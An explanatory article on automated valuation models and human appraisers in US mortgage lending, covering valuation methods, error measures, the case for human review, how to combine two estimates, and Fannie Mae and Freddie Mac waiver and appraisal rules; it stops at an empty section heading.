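# Human appraisers as a check on automated property valuations

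## How models and appraisers value a home

An automated valuation model (AVM) is a program that estimates a home's market value from data, with no appraiser judging the individual case. An appraiser is a licensed or certified professional who gives an opinion of that value; in Europe the title is usually valuer or surveyor. Mortgage lenders use both. *Governing the Ascendancy of Automated Valuation Models* (Brown and Engler, 2023) traces statistical models of land value back to at least 1922 and their use on houses to the 1970s. By 2023, roughly two dozen firms supplied models to American lenders. For most of that history, models assisted appraisers, who decided the value. US regulators and the big mortgage buyers now allow more loans to go ahead on a model's estimate, and lenders differ on when a person should still check, correct or replace it.

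### Why a lender needs a value

A lender whose borrower stops paying can take the home and sell it, so the lender wants to know how much the home would sell for. The loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan divided by the home's value, measures the lender's protection. A $320,000 loan on a home valued at $400,000 has a ratio of 80%, which leaves the lender a cushion of $80,000. With the same borrower and loan, if the home is worth only $360,000, the ratio rises to 89% and the cushion falls to $40,000.

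Small differences in value can matter too. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, caps the loan-to-value ratio and adjusts its prices based on it. Under Fannie Mae's *Loan-to-Value (LTV) Ratios* (2022), lenders truncate the ratio to two decimal places and then round up to the next whole percent. The same loan therefore counts as 81% if the home is valued at $399,000.

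"Value" here means market value, which Fannie Mae's *Definition of Market Value* (2025) describes as "the most probable price that a property should bring" in an open market, given informed and typically motivated parties, reasonable time on the market, and no special financing or concessions. This is a forecast of a typical outcome, so the price in any single sale can differ from it.

### The appraiser's sales comparison

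In a traditional appraisal, the appraiser who signs the report also inspects the property. In desktop and hybrid appraisals, the appraiser works from records or from someone else's inspection. Appraisers rely mainly on sales comparison, estimating a home's value from the prices of similar homes that sold recently.

The appraiser first chooses the comparables. Fannie Mae's *Comparable Sales* (2025) calls for at least three closed sales, normally from the past 12 months and preferably from the same neighbourhood, with a similar site, room count, finished area, style and condition. This choice requires judgement, because a nine-month-old sale that needs only a correction for time may be better evidence than a one-month-old sale that needs several corrections. In a rural area with few sales, the appraiser may use more distant or older ones, but has to explain why.

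The appraiser then adjusts each comparable's price to what it would have been if that home had matched the one being appraised, deducting for a larger home and adding for a smaller one. Fannie Mae's *Adjustments to Comparable Sales* (2025) requires these adjustments to reflect what local buyers pay, so a rule-of-thumb $20 per square foot is wrong where market analysis supports $100. The appraiser also adjusts for price changes since the comparable's contract date, using evidence such as a house price index. If the seller paid some of the buyer's costs, the appraiser deducts the amount this added to the price, which may be less than the seller paid.

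Suppose the home has 1,900 square feet, and buyers in the area pay $100 for each extra square foot. The figures are invented.

| | Sale A | Sale B | Sale C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $390,000 | $415,000 | $380,000 |
| Square feet | 1,800 | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Adjustment for size | +$10,000 | −$10,000 | none |
| Adjustment for seller's concession | none | −$4,000 | none |
| Adjustment for a 3% market rise since the contract | none | none | +$11,400 |
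| Adjusted price | $400,000 | $401,000 | $391,400 |

At $20 per square foot, the adjusted prices of sales A and B would be $392,000 and $409,000, which is $17,000 apart instead of $1,000. A bad adjustment rate often produces a wide gap like this, but with three sales it can also go unnoticed.

Last, the appraiser reconciles the adjusted prices to one figure. The figure must lie within their range, and the appraiser must explain which sales they gave the most weight and why. Here sale A needed only one small adjustment, so $400,000 is a natural answer. An appraiser who trusted sale C more could defend $395,000. Some appraisals also include a value based on land and construction costs, or one based on rent. Fannie Mae's *Valuation Analysis and Reconciliation* (2025) forbids plain averaging of the results and allows a weighted average only with an explanation. Under Fannie Mae's *Uniform Appraisal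 Dataset (UAD) 3.6 Policy* (2025), these rules still apply in the new report format, which became compulsory on 2 November 2026.

### The main kinds of model

A model uses thousands of sales instead of the three or four that an appraiser picks by hand. The International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO), the professional body for property-tax valuers, divides model building into two tasks in its *Standard on Automated Valuation Models (AVMs)* (2018). Specification means choosing the variables and the form of the equation, and calibration means computing from sales how much each variable counts. Under the standard, a model should have at least five sales per variable and preferably fifteen. The data cover the property, its location and the market, and most come from public records. Brown and Engler add listings, past mortgages and foreclosures, and call past sale prices the most important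 input.

Some models simply automate the appraiser's method: software filters for similar homes and takes an average of their prices, weighted by similarity. The traditional alternative is hedonic regression, which treats a home as a bundle of features and estimates a price for each:

log(price) = a + b₁ × (floor area) + b₂ × (bathrooms) + b₃ × (age) + … + error

Analysts use the logarithm of the price because many features change the price by a percentage. If b₂, the coefficient for bathrooms, is 0.05, an extra bathroom adds about 5%. Anyone can read the coefficients and dispute them. But the analyst has to guess the shape of each feature's relationship to price in advance, and a straight line for age fits badly where both new and Victorian houses sell at a premium.

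Tree-based machine learning can pick up curved relationships and combinations of features without an analyst specifying them. A regression tree splits past sales into groups by cut-offs, say above or below 1,500 square feet and then north or south of some line, and assigns each home the average price of its group. Gradient boosting, the most common version in recent valuation research, fits one small tree, fits another to the errors that remain, and repeats the process many times. The estimate is the sum of all the trees, so the model has no simple coefficient for a feature such as a bathroom.

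Boosted trees are usually the most accurate method, but their advantage varies by place. Stang, Krämer and colleagues (2022), in *From human business to machine learning*, compared four methods on 1.2 million German homes. Boosted trees did best nationally, but regression or automated comparison did best in some regions, and trees lost their advantage where data were sparse. The study tested the methods against appraisers' valuations from a banking group's lending business, so it ranks them by how well they reproduce those valuations.

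The tax assessor in Cook County, Illinois, replaced local regressions and undocumented manual adjustments with boosted trees and richer data. Liu (2026) found in *Fairness Drift* that the mean error, measured against sale prices, fell from 40.0% to 28.0% in Chicago, but only from 17.1% to 15.9% in the northern suburbs, where the old values were already fairly accurate. Because the data improved along with the algorithm, the improvement in Chicago cannot be attributed to the trees alone.

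Repeat-sales models need far less information. They compare two prices of the same home at different dates, combine many such pairs into an index, and use the index to update an old price. A home that sold for $300,000 before a 40% rise in the local index gets a value of $420,000. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae, builds its index from more than 100 million sale and refinance transactions. Calhoun, in *House Price Indexes HPI Technical Description*, traces the method to a 1989 paper by Case and Shiller. Because these models compare a home with itself, they don't need data on its features, provided nobody has added a storey or neglected the roof. They can't value a home with no earlier price. According to Brown and Engler, the best current models are mostly hedonic models, often using machine learning, with a correction for regional price trends.

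### What the data leave out

Buyers walk through a home and pay for inspections before they agree a price, so they know much more about it than property records show. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* that this gap pulls property-tax values towards the local average, so cheap homes are valued too high and expensive ones too low. They found this pattern in 98% of the US counties they studied. Only 16% of assessors' offices in a 2019 survey used automated valuation models (AVMs), so the 98% figure doesn't show how lenders' models perform, but the same mechanism applies to any estimate that lacks relevant features. If two houses have identical records but one has a ruined interior, a model that works from those records gives both the same value, even though the ruined house is worse security for a loan.

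Alterations cause a similar problem. If an owner converts a garage without telling the authorities, the public record still shows a garage, but an appraiser on site can see the conversion. Vendors have started to narrow this gap by using image-recognition software to rate a home's condition from photographs. Some research models, such as the one in *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features* (2026), also use the listing's text. Image recognition can only rate what has been photographed, and sellers choose what to photograph.

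Models may also lack very recent sales. In a new development, the latest prices may not have reached public records or listing databases, but Fannie Mae lets the appraiser confirm them from the builder's settlement papers. Appraisers can also cite pending contracts and current listings as support. A model without such data relies on past price trends continuing. Liu found that in the southern suburbs of Cook County, prices in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, then stalled in 2023, just as the new model's values took effect. Those values were too high where prices had risen fastest. In Chicago, prices in the fast-rising neighbourhoods kept rising, and the same algorithm's values there were too low.

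Appraisals have different weaknesses. Three comparables are a small sample, and choosing a different three can change the estimate. When a home is being sold, the appraiser also normally knows the contract price, which the buyer and seller have already agreed on and which lenders' models do not use. This price is evidence of the home's value, but knowing it could also bias the appraiser toward it.

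When data are too thin, vendors of lending models often return no value. Brown and Engler report an estimate by one of these vendors, HouseCanary, that a model alone is adequate for only 40% of homes.

### Measuring error and confidence

The standard measure is the absolute percentage error, which is the gap between the estimate and the sale price as a percentage of the sale price, regardless of which is higher. In the five invented sales here, the last home had a gutted interior that appeared in no record.

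| Sale price | Estimate | Error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $206,000 | +3% | 3% |
| $300,000 | $288,000 | −4% | 4% |
| $400,000 | $420,000 | +5% | 5% |
| $500,000 | $470,000 | −6% | 6% |
| $250,000 | $355,000 | +42% | 42% |

The median absolute error, the middle value, is 5%, and the mean is 12%. Both are correct, but a vendor will naturally prefer to quote 5%. The median is the industry's usual choice, according to *GenZ* (2025), a study of models that use listing photographs. It describes the error on an ordinary home well but is barely affected by very large errors. Lenders have reason to care about those errors, because an 80% loan on the last estimate would be $284,000, more than the home sold for.

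Absolute error does not distinguish bias from scatter. Bias is the average error with its sign kept, here +8%, and scatter is the spread of the errors around that average. A model that is 5% too high on every home has the same absolute error as one that is 5% too high on half of them and 5% too low on the rest. The lender can correct the constant overestimate by dividing every value by 1.05, but can reduce scatter only with better information about each home.

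These measures describe a batch of past estimates. A model may also supply a confidence score, which indicates how reliable its estimate for a particular home is. Vendors have long used private scales, so three of them might rate the same property "92", "B" and "High" (Dohnert, 2025, *MISMO Launches Confidence Score Standard for AVMs*). MISMO, the US mortgage industry's standards body, therefore introduced a common score from 0% to 100%, tied to the chance that the estimate is within 10% of market value. After leading vendors put the score into use, MISMO made it a formal recommendation (MISMO, 2026).

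An estimate of $400,000 with a score of 85% should mean that 85 of 100 such estimates fall within 10% of market value. If this one does, the home is worth between about $364,000 and $444,000. At the bottom of that range, the $320,000 loan is 88% of the home's value, so even an estimate within 10% can leave the lender with little more than half the cushion it expected. The score doesn't measure how far off the other 15 estimates are. The score is also an estimate itself, so someone has to check it against later sales.

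### The sale price as a yardstick

Nobody can observe market value. The closest measure is the price in an arm's-length sale, one between parties with no prior connection, because the buyer and seller have money at stake and have seen the property. Almost every accuracy figure for a model or an appraiser uses this price as the benchmark.

A home's sale price is only one of the prices it could have sold for. A buyer in a hurry or a seller's concession can change the price. Even estimates that matched every home's market value exactly would therefore show some absolute error when compared with sale prices.

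Sold homes are also a selected group. Smith and colleagues studied 26 million sales and followed the common practice of excluding foreclosures, on the assumption that a forced auction does not reveal a home's underlying value. They found no significant differences in key characteristics between sold homes and assessed homes generally. This is reassuring for tax purposes but less so for lenders, because their losses come from the forced sales that the sample excludes.

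A test can also overstate a model's accuracy when the model's inputs include a strong clue to the sale price. Zillow's public estimates look much more accurate for homes on the market than for others because, as *GenZ* notes, they draw on the agent's asking price.

A refinancing has no sale price to check a valuation against, because the owner replaces one loan with another and nobody buys the home. The lender also loses a safeguard. For a purchase, Fannie Mae uses the lower of the sale price and the appraised value, so if the contract price is $400,000 and the loan is $320,000, an appraisal of $420,000 leaves the loan-to-value ratio at 80%. For a refinancing, it uses the appraised value alone, and the same appraisal lowers the ratio to 77%. An overvaluation that would not affect the ratio in a purchase therefore makes a refinancing look safer than it is. Such values can also enter models,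 because some repeat-sales indices treat refinancing appraisals as prices, as Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's sister company, describes. Anyone testing refinancing values has to wait for a later sale and correct for market movement in between, or compare one estimate with another, which shows only whether they agree.

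## The arguments for keeping an appraiser, and when a second estimate helps

Appraisers' organisations make most of the case for human review, and their members earn their living from it. Estate agents support them. The National Association of Realtors' *Valuation Issues Update* says that appraisals contribute to the safety and soundness of mortgage lending. The opposing case comes mainly from firms that sell models and from lenders that want faster, cheaper loans. These interests don't make either side wrong, but each argument depends on conditions that its supporters seldom state.

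### Things that appear in no record

Someone inside a house can notice a leaking roof or a smell of damp that no database contains. Vendors accept that models have this weakness. The vendor Veros calls property condition "the historical challenge in automated valuation" in *Veros Launches VeroVISION to Deliver Objective AI-Driven Property Condition Assessments*, a press release reprinted by AI Spectrum India.

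The argument holds only if the missing feature matters to buyers and the appraiser notices it and prices it roughly right. Pricing it is probably the hardest part, because three comparables rarely include another house with the same fault.

Even then, this is more an argument for visiting the home than for using an appraiser. In a hybrid appraisal, someone other than the appraiser inspects the home. The Appraisal Institute, a professional body for American appraisers, urged caution in March 2025 about Freddie Mac research that favoured wider use of hybrids. A desktop appraiser doesn't visit the home, and so has much less of this advantage over a model.

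### Unusual homes and turning markets

A model calibrated on thousands of ordinary sales has little relevant data when it values a converted chapel, but an appraiser can look more widely for evidence. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) gives a general reason why this might work: people think in terms of causes and can learn from a few examples, while most models need many examples and do badly when conditions differ from those in their data. For example, an appraiser who hears that a town's main employer is closing can lower a value before the effect shows up in any sale.

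The Mortgage Bankers Association's *The State of Automated Valuation Models in the Age of Big Data* (2019), a lenders' paper in favour of wider use of models, replies that scarce data make every kind of valuation difficult, and names unique, expensive, distressed and rural homes. So a large model error on the chapel is a reason to use an appraiser only if the appraiser's error there is smaller, or at least different.

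The same goes for markets where prices are changing direction, such as the southern suburbs of Cook County. If the appraiser and the model rely on the same outdated sales, they will be wrong in the same direction. The appraiser helps only by using newer evidence, such as pending contracts, and giving it enough weight.

Developers say they have reduced their models' dependence on recent sales. The property-data company ATTOM (2026) rebuilt its model around more than 30 years of sales, adjusted for time, and reports a median error of 2.9% across 98 million US homes. WRENews' *ATTOM Unveils AI-Powered AVM* adds that more than 80% of the values fell within 10% of the sale price. If the errors followed a bell curve, a median of 2.9% would put about 98% of values within 10%. If the true share is close to 80%, a sizeable minority of homes have errors far above the median, and a lender might want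 a person to appraise those homes.

A lender doesn't always need a person to find the homes that are hard for models to value. The Mortgage Bankers Association suggests running several good models and looking more closely at any home that none of them can value with confidence.

### False data

The Appraisal Institute's *Data quality, reserve studies, and new tools for appraisers* (2026) argues that AI systems "cannot independently determine whether underlying data is accurate". Floor area, condition and renovation history may differ between sources, and a model will turn a wrong entry into a precise-looking value. Appraisers are trained to spot such inconsistencies. The American Society of Appraisers (2026), another professional body, holds that appraisers have the same duty to check AI output as any other information.

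Altered photographs add to the problem. Real Estate News (2026) reports that since January California has required agents to disclose digitally altered images in property advertisements and link to the originals. New York warned consumers about AI images in late 2025 but did not require disclosure. Software that rates a home's condition from its listing would count a kitchen that exists only in the picture. An appraiser who visits the home would not make this mistake, but a desktop appraiser looking at the same picture might. The argument therefore holds only if the reviewer has a separate source of facts and enough time to use it.

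Developers can partly answer this objection by comparing sources. According to the Mortgage Bankers Association, vendors combine public records, listings, building permits and inspections, and can resolve conflicts between them. This works if at least one source is right, but not if they all repeat the same mistaken record.

### Someone to answer for the value

*Five Reasons AI Cannot Replace Real Estate Appraisers*, from the appraisers' trade magazine Working RE, begins with the legal requirement that a licensed or certified human do an appraisal. This explains why appraisers still have work, but it doesn't show that the law is wise. A better reason to keep them is that a licensed person can explain a value to a borrower or a court, and can lose the licence for careless work.

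Regulators and standard-setters allow the tools but have kept this responsibility with the appraiser. TALCB, which licenses appraisers in Texas, publicised draft national guidance that would let appraisers use AI and models if they still comply with existing professional standards. Similarly, European rules let a valuer use a model only when satisfied about its relevance, inputs and outputs, as Matysiak (2023) explains in *Assessing the accuracy of individual property values estimated by automated valuation models*. Matysiak adds that vendors would have to disclose more for valuers to judge this. A valuer who cannot find out how a model reached its figure can hardly vouch for it, even if they sign the report.

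Accountability could justify review even if appraisers were no more accurate than models, but only if the written explanation describes how the appraiser really reached the value and somebody acts on bad work. Lenders reply that fixed rules are easier to oversee than individual judgement, and that the lender is responsible for validating any model it uses. An auditor can rerun a model on the same data and get the same answer. Some software also breaks an estimate down by feature, which can explain why a model returned $400,000 but doesn't show whether the recorded floor area was correct.

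### The case for relying on the model

Model developers put most weight on testing. A Mortgage Bankers Association paper describes monthly or quarterly tests on tens of thousands of homes in a single market, which show a lender how often a model misses by more than 10%. An individual appraiser values far fewer homes, and usually knows the contract price when a home is being sold, so nobody can run an equivalent test. In the paper's industry index for 2018, models returned a value for nearly 95% of the homes submitted and came within 10% of the benchmark in over 90% of cases. The index averages only the better half of vendors in each test, so it describes the models a careful lender would choose.

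An automated model also has the advantage of applying the same rules to every home without pressure to please a client, whereas an appraiser may lean towards the agreed price. A loan officer could still inflate the valuation by trying several models and keeping the highest value, so the Mortgage Bankers Association wants to keep loan staff out of the choice of model.

The association also expects fixed rules to reduce human bias. Steinley (2023), testifying for appraisers at a federal hearing on appraisal bias, called it "potentially short-sighted and dangerous" to think policy could remove bias this way, since some of it is systemic. Zhu, Neal and Young, researchers at the Urban Institute and Yale Law School, see great promise in models for cutting costs and improving accuracy, but warn that models can produce racial disparities even without data on race.

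Research on other kinds of decisions gives lenders another reason to doubt that a human reviewer will improve a good model's valuations. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) review studies of people who decide with AI advice. They report that a good model usually improves a person's decisions, but that in the vast majority of cases the two together do worse than the model alone. A lender that adds a reviewer to a good model could therefore be paying for a less accurate value. However, Rastogi and colleagues point out that many such experiments used untrained online workers, or gave people no information beyond what the model had. An appraiser is trained, and one who has walked through a house may know things about it that the model doesn't.

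Few participants in the debate want to abolish either human appraisals or automated valuations. Even the Mortgage Bankers Association would keep on-site appraisals for risky loans and unusual homes. Much of the disagreement is therefore over which homes need one.

### Combining two estimates

Suppose a lender has two unbiased estimates of the same home's value, one from a model and one from a reviewer who has not seen the model's figure. Let σM and σR be the standard deviations of the model's and the reviewer's percentage errors, and let ρ be the correlation between those errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. For bell-shaped errors, a standard deviation of 10% corresponds to a median absolute error of about 6.7%.

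The lender puts weight w on the model and 1 − w on the reviewer:

combined value = w × model + (1 − w) × reviewer

The variance of the combined error, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

w²σM² + (1 − w)²σR² + 2w(1 − w)ρσMσR

The last term is the cost of shared mistakes. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the model:

w = (σR² − ρσMσR) / (σM² + σR² − 2ρσMσR)

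With that weight, the variance of the combined error is

σM²σR²(1 − ρ²) / (σM² + σR² − 2ρσMσR)

A less accurate reviewer helps only if shifting a little weight from the model to the reviewer, starting with all of it on the model, lowers the variance. This happens when ρσR < σM, or equivalently when ρ < σM/σR.

If a model has an error of 10%, a reviewer has an error of 12%, and the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the best weight on the model is (144 − 36) / (100 + 144 − 72), or 0.63, and the combined error is 8.7%. If the model's estimate is $400,000 and the reviewer's is $370,000, the combined estimate is about $389,000.

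| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the model | Combined error | Error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 8.7% | 8.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 9.98% | 10.4% |
| 0.83 | 1.00 | 10.0% | 10.5% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the reviewer reduces the error by only 0.02 percentage points, and at 0.83 (10/12) there is no reduction. Above that point, the reviewer's weight in the formula is negative, which means moving the value away from the reviewer's opinion, something a lender would be unlikely to do.

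A weighted average lies between the two estimates, so it can be more accurate than both only when one is too high and the other too low. If the errors are bell-shaped, the estimates miss in opposite directions for about 40% of homes when the correlation between their errors is 0.3, but only about 20% when it is 0.8.

A reviewer helps by making errors that are independent of the model's, even when the reviewer is less accurate. If the model's error is 10%, a reviewer with an error of 15% and a correlation of 0.1 with the model's errors would bring the combined error down to 8.7%. A reviewer with an error of 10% but a correlation of 0.8 would bring it down only to 9.5%.

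In practice a lender has to estimate the weights from past cases, and poorly chosen weights reduce accuracy. In this example, a simple average of the two figures is less accurate than the model alone once the correlation passes 0.65. Bias also carries into the combined value, so if the reviewer's estimates run 5% high, the combined value at a correlation of 0.3 is nearly 2% too high.

Measuring errors against sale prices also makes them look more alike than they are, because both errors include the same gap between the home's sale price and its market value. If prices scatter by 6% around market value, this gap alone would produce the correlation of 0.3 in the example.

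The best weight also differs from home to home. Suppose that for the converted chapel, the model's error is 30% and the appraiser's is 15%. At the same correlation of 0.3, the best weight on the model drops to 0.11, and the combined error is 14.7%, barely better than the appraiser's. For such a home, the lender could use the appraisal alone. Rastogi and colleagues call this routing, where each case goes to either the person or the model, whichever is likely to do better.

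A second estimate can also help flag valuations that need checking. For commercial property, *Beyond the Three Approaches* (2026) lists a gap between a model's value and a traditional one as a warning sign, alongside slow sales and low trading volumes. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, the gap between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 13%, so a 10% gap is routine. A gap above 30% should occur for only about 2% of homes and probably deserves a second look.

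### Why the two estimates differ

Hemmer and colleagues trace the possible gains from using both an appraiser and a model to two sources. Information asymmetry means one has facts the other lacks. An appraiser may know that a house's interior is ruined, while the model draws on thousands of sales, more than any appraiser could study. Capability asymmetry means they have the same facts but process them differently. From the same 200 sales, a model may detect a small premium for corner plots that a person would miss, and a person may recognise a crack as subsidence in a photograph the model also has.

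They also divide the gain into two parts, one from picking the closer estimate for each home and the other from combining the estimates into a value closer than either. Suppose a home is worth $400,000, the model estimates $430,000 and the appraiser estimates $385,000. Picking the appraiser's figure leaves an error of $15,000, while averaging the two leaves $7,500. But the lender doesn't know which estimate is closer when it has to choose, so it may not achieve a large possible gain.

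Professionals can misjudge how much their own evidence overlaps with a model's. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not, on average, improve the diagnoses of 227 professional radiologists, even though the predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

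An appraiser could also mistake a model's agreement for confirmation when both figures rest on the same few sales. A reviewer who sees the model's value first may shift their own estimate towards it. Experiments with house prices have tested this effect.

### How long the information advantage may last

Models increasingly use the photographs and descriptions that once gave human appraisers an advantage. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025) survey this research in *Multimodal Machine Learning for Real Estate Appraisal* and conclude that models combining several kinds of data predict prices significantly better than those using one or a few.

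*LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features* gives some of the clearest figures, based on 52,917 Australian sales from 2021 to 2023 and about 264,000 photographs. A language model extracted facts from each listing's text, such as the distance to shops or a recent renovation. Image software sorted the photographs into indoor, outdoor, mixed and floor-plan groups and turned their visual patterns into numbers for a boosted-tree model. The study reports errors on a normalised scale, not as percentages of the price.

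| Data used | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Property and area data | 0.217 |
| With listing text | 0.110 |
| With photographs | 0.097 |
| With both | 0.079 |

The full model's error is 64% below the starting point, but the starting point was weak. It is 38% below the 0.128 scored by a rival model that made better use of location and had no photographs or descriptions. Floor plans contributed least of the four image groups. The researchers also picked the test homes at random from the same three years, so the result doesn't show how the model would do in a later market.

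Replacing the small language model with stronger commercial ones made little difference, and the best configuration reached 0.077. The gain seems to have come more from the extra information than from the model's ability to interpret it.

Other results are less impressive. *GenZ* used GPT-5 to turn photographs of 535 American homes into text, then searched for features that explained the prices. Its median error was about 12%, compared with 38% when GPT-5 proposed the features itself. That comparison tests two ways of choosing features, so it doesn't measure what the photographs added. The 12% is also worse than the 7% that Zillow reports for homes not on the market, although Zillow has far more data. Restb.ai states in *Property Condition* that its photo-based condition scores reduce models' mean error by up to 18%, but that is a best case, and the company sells the scores.

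People may still learn more from a photograph of a house than software does. In *From platforms to price*, Koch, Despotovic and colleagues (2025) had researchers with valuation training rate Austrian houses as good, average or bad from exterior photographs, then trained a neural network to do the same. On 694 listings, adding the human ratings to a price model cut its typical error by 8%, while adding the network's ratings cut it by 4%. With the human ratings, the model valued a house in bad condition 46% below a similar one in good condition, compared with 25% below when it used the network's ratings. The network's rating matched the human rating for only about 60% of houses. The study used asking prices rather than sale prices. The network also had few examples to learn from, so a larger system might close much of the gap.

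General-purpose AI models also have trouble with some of the relevant skills. In *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place* (2026), models that looked only at street-view images estimated house prices with mean errors of 2.08 to 2.97 on the study's scale, compared with 0.17 to 0.24 for the median of neighbouring areas. The reference prices were too coarse to show whether images can distinguish houses within one ZIP code. On a separate task, the models detected only 5% to 24% of damage cases. In *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (2025), Geerts, Reusens and colleagues found that language models gave competitive price estimates when shown well-chosen examples of similar and nearby homes, but were overconfident about their price ranges and had limited spatial reasoning.

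As models improve, reviewers have to be more independent to be useful. If photographs cut the model's error from 10% to 7% and the reviewer's stays at 12%, the correlation between their errors at which the reviewer stops helping falls from 0.83 to 0.58. At a correlation of 0.3, the reviewer would then reduce the error by only 0.3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 before. A desktop reviewer looking at the same photographs as the model might reduce it by even less.

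These advances help least with refinancing. An owner who isn't selling usually has no current listing, so a model has no recent photographs or description to use until someone visits and photographs the home.

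## How lenders combine models, inspections and appraisers

American lenders sell many of their mortgages, so the companies that buy the loans largely decide how a home is valued. The two biggest buyers, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, accept five arrangements, ranging from no appraiser to an appraiser who walks through the house. Fannie Mae's *More innovative, efficient ways to establish a property's market value* suggests waiving the appraisal for lower-risk loans on homes with plenty of data, and using a traditional appraisal for complex properties and places where data are sparse.

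The arrangements also differ in who pays if the value is wrong. A lender that sells a loan makes promises about it, called representations and warranties, including that the home is adequate security. If a promise proves false, the loan's buyer can make the lender take the loan back, so relief from the promise about value is worth money to the lender.

Fannie Mae's current rules look like this in outline:

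| Arrangement | Who inspects | Who sets the value | Who answers to Fannie Mae | Main loans that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal waiver | Nobody | Nobody; the contract price or lender's estimate stands | Lender has relief on value | Certain loans on one-unit homes under $1 million |
| Waiver with property data | Trained data collector | Nobody, as above | Lender, for condition but not value | Similar homes, with higher loan-to-value ratios on purchases |
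| Desktop appraisal | Nobody | Appraiser | Lender, with relief on value if the report scores well | Purchases of one-unit main homes, up to 90% |
| Hybrid appraisal | Trained data collector | Appraiser | Same as desktop | Most existing one-unit homes, including flats |
| Traditional appraisal | The appraiser who signs | Appraiser | Same as desktop | Always available |

### Waivers

With an appraisal waiver, the loan goes ahead without an appraisal or an inspection. Fannie Mae, which calls this "value acceptance", accepts the lender's figure after its software has compared it with data on the home and the market. That figure is the contract price for a purchase and an estimate for a refinancing. Freddie Mac's rules, as reprinted in Homebuyer.com's *Freddie Mac Guidelines*, let the lender take the estimate from the borrower, a model or an online valuation site, but require written procedures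 that forbid changing it to obtain a waiver or better loan terms. A refinancing has no contract price to check an owner's optimistic estimate against, so these procedures and the software's comparison are the main safeguards.

Appraisal waivers still rely partly on appraisers. Under *B4-1.4-10, Value Acceptance* (2026), Fannie Mae generally considers a waiver only if its database has an earlier appraisal of the same home. It disregards an earlier appraisal that its software flagged as too high or could not score. A Fannie Mae waiver therefore usually means relying on an old appraisal for longer. If a home gets several waivers in a row, that appraisal is older each time and won't show later damage, such as a roof that has begun to leak.

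Fannie Mae considers appraisal waivers for one-unit main and second homes, and for refinancing investment properties. It excludes buildings with two to four units, manufactured homes, proposed construction and any home priced or estimated at $1 million or more. *Freddie Mac Guidelines* excludes all investment properties but allows a home at exactly $1 million. It also excludes sales between parties with a prior connection, where the price is poor evidence of value.

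The lender sometimes has to turn a waiver down. Fannie Mae requires an appraisal if the law does, if the borrower needs rent from the home to qualify, or if the lender believes its information about the property warrants one. Freddie Mac's examples of problems that warrant an appraisal include contaminated land, an active roof leak and a failing foundation. A lender might learn about these from the sales contract or the buyer's inspection. Under Freddie Mac's *Bulletin 2025-1* (2025), minor defects no longer prevent a waiver.

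A lender could exploit waivers by accepting them on homes it suspects are overpriced and ordering appraisals on the rest, which would leave Fannie Mae with the worst risks. Fannie Mae forbids this kind of selection and may monitor which offers a lender accepts. It also withdraws the waiver once the lender has obtained an appraisal, so the lender can't discard an appraisal it dislikes and go back to the contract price.

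### Waivers with an inspection

A waiver with property data adds a visit to the home but no opinion of value. The visitor, called a data collector, may be an estate agent, an insurance inspector or an appraiser. According to Fannie Mae's *B4-1.4-11, Value Acceptance + Property Data* (2025), the data collector inspects the home inside and out using an app on a hand-held device, takes photographs and produces a floor plan. The collector also has to report structural problems and significant unfinished work.

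The lender must make sure collectors have training, an annual background check and no interest in the sale. It then examines the descriptions and photographs and promises Fannie Mae that the home has no safety or structural problems. If the photographs show a suspicious crack, the lender may need a report from a qualified professional, and it must document any necessary repair before selling the loan.

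At Freddie Mac, an inspection can leave the lender with more liability than a plain waiver does. A plain waiver relieves the lender of liability for the home's value, condition and marketability. When an inspection produces a property data report, the relief in the reprinted *Freddie Mac Guidelines* covers only value. This makes some sense, because the lender has evidence of the home's condition, but it also gives a lender with a choice of waivers a reason to prefer the one without an inspection. Freddie Mac limits this by preventing a lender that has already obtained a report from switching back to a plain waiver.

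### The three kinds of appraisal

Under the rules reprinted in Homebuyer.com's *Fannie Mae Guidelines*, the owner or an agent may supply photographs and a floor plan for a desktop appraisal, but the appraiser must use a disinterested source to verify information from anyone with a financial interest in the deal. The appraiser also can't assume that a kitchen is sound and make the value depend on a later check. If the evidence is too weak to support a credible value, the appraiser can't complete the desktop appraisal.

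Fannie Mae limits desktop appraisals to purchases of one-unit main homes, excluding flats, with a loan-to-value ratio of up to 90%. These limits mostly keep desktop appraisals to transactions that have a contract price as a second piece of evidence.

A hybrid appraisal uses the same kind of property data as an inspection-based waiver, but an appraiser then sets the value. The appraiser can also use other sources and remains responsible for the opinion of value. Under Fannie Mae's *B4-1.2-03, Hybrid Appraisals* (2025), the lender remains responsible for the accuracy of the property description. If an appraiser collects the data under one assignment and values the home under a later one, the appraisal still counts as a hybrid.

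Freddie Mac has some evidence that splitting the work needn't make the inspection worse. In its own tests, hybrid reports were about twice as likely as traditional ones to identify and report a home's condition in line with Freddie Mac's requirements (Freddie Mac, 2026). A standard checklist with compulsory photographs could plausibly explain this. But the tests measured how well reports described condition, and an accurate description doesn't guarantee an accurate value. The company also gives only the ratio, so the improvement could be from 10% to 20% of reports or from 45% to 90%.

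Fannie Mae always allows a traditional appraisal and requires one for many loans outside the other programmes, including loans on two- to four-unit buildings, loans on manufactured homes, and loans that a person underwrites without the company's software. An exterior-only appraisal, done from the street, doesn't count as a traditional appraisal, and Fannie Mae doesn't currently accept it.

### The 2025 expansion

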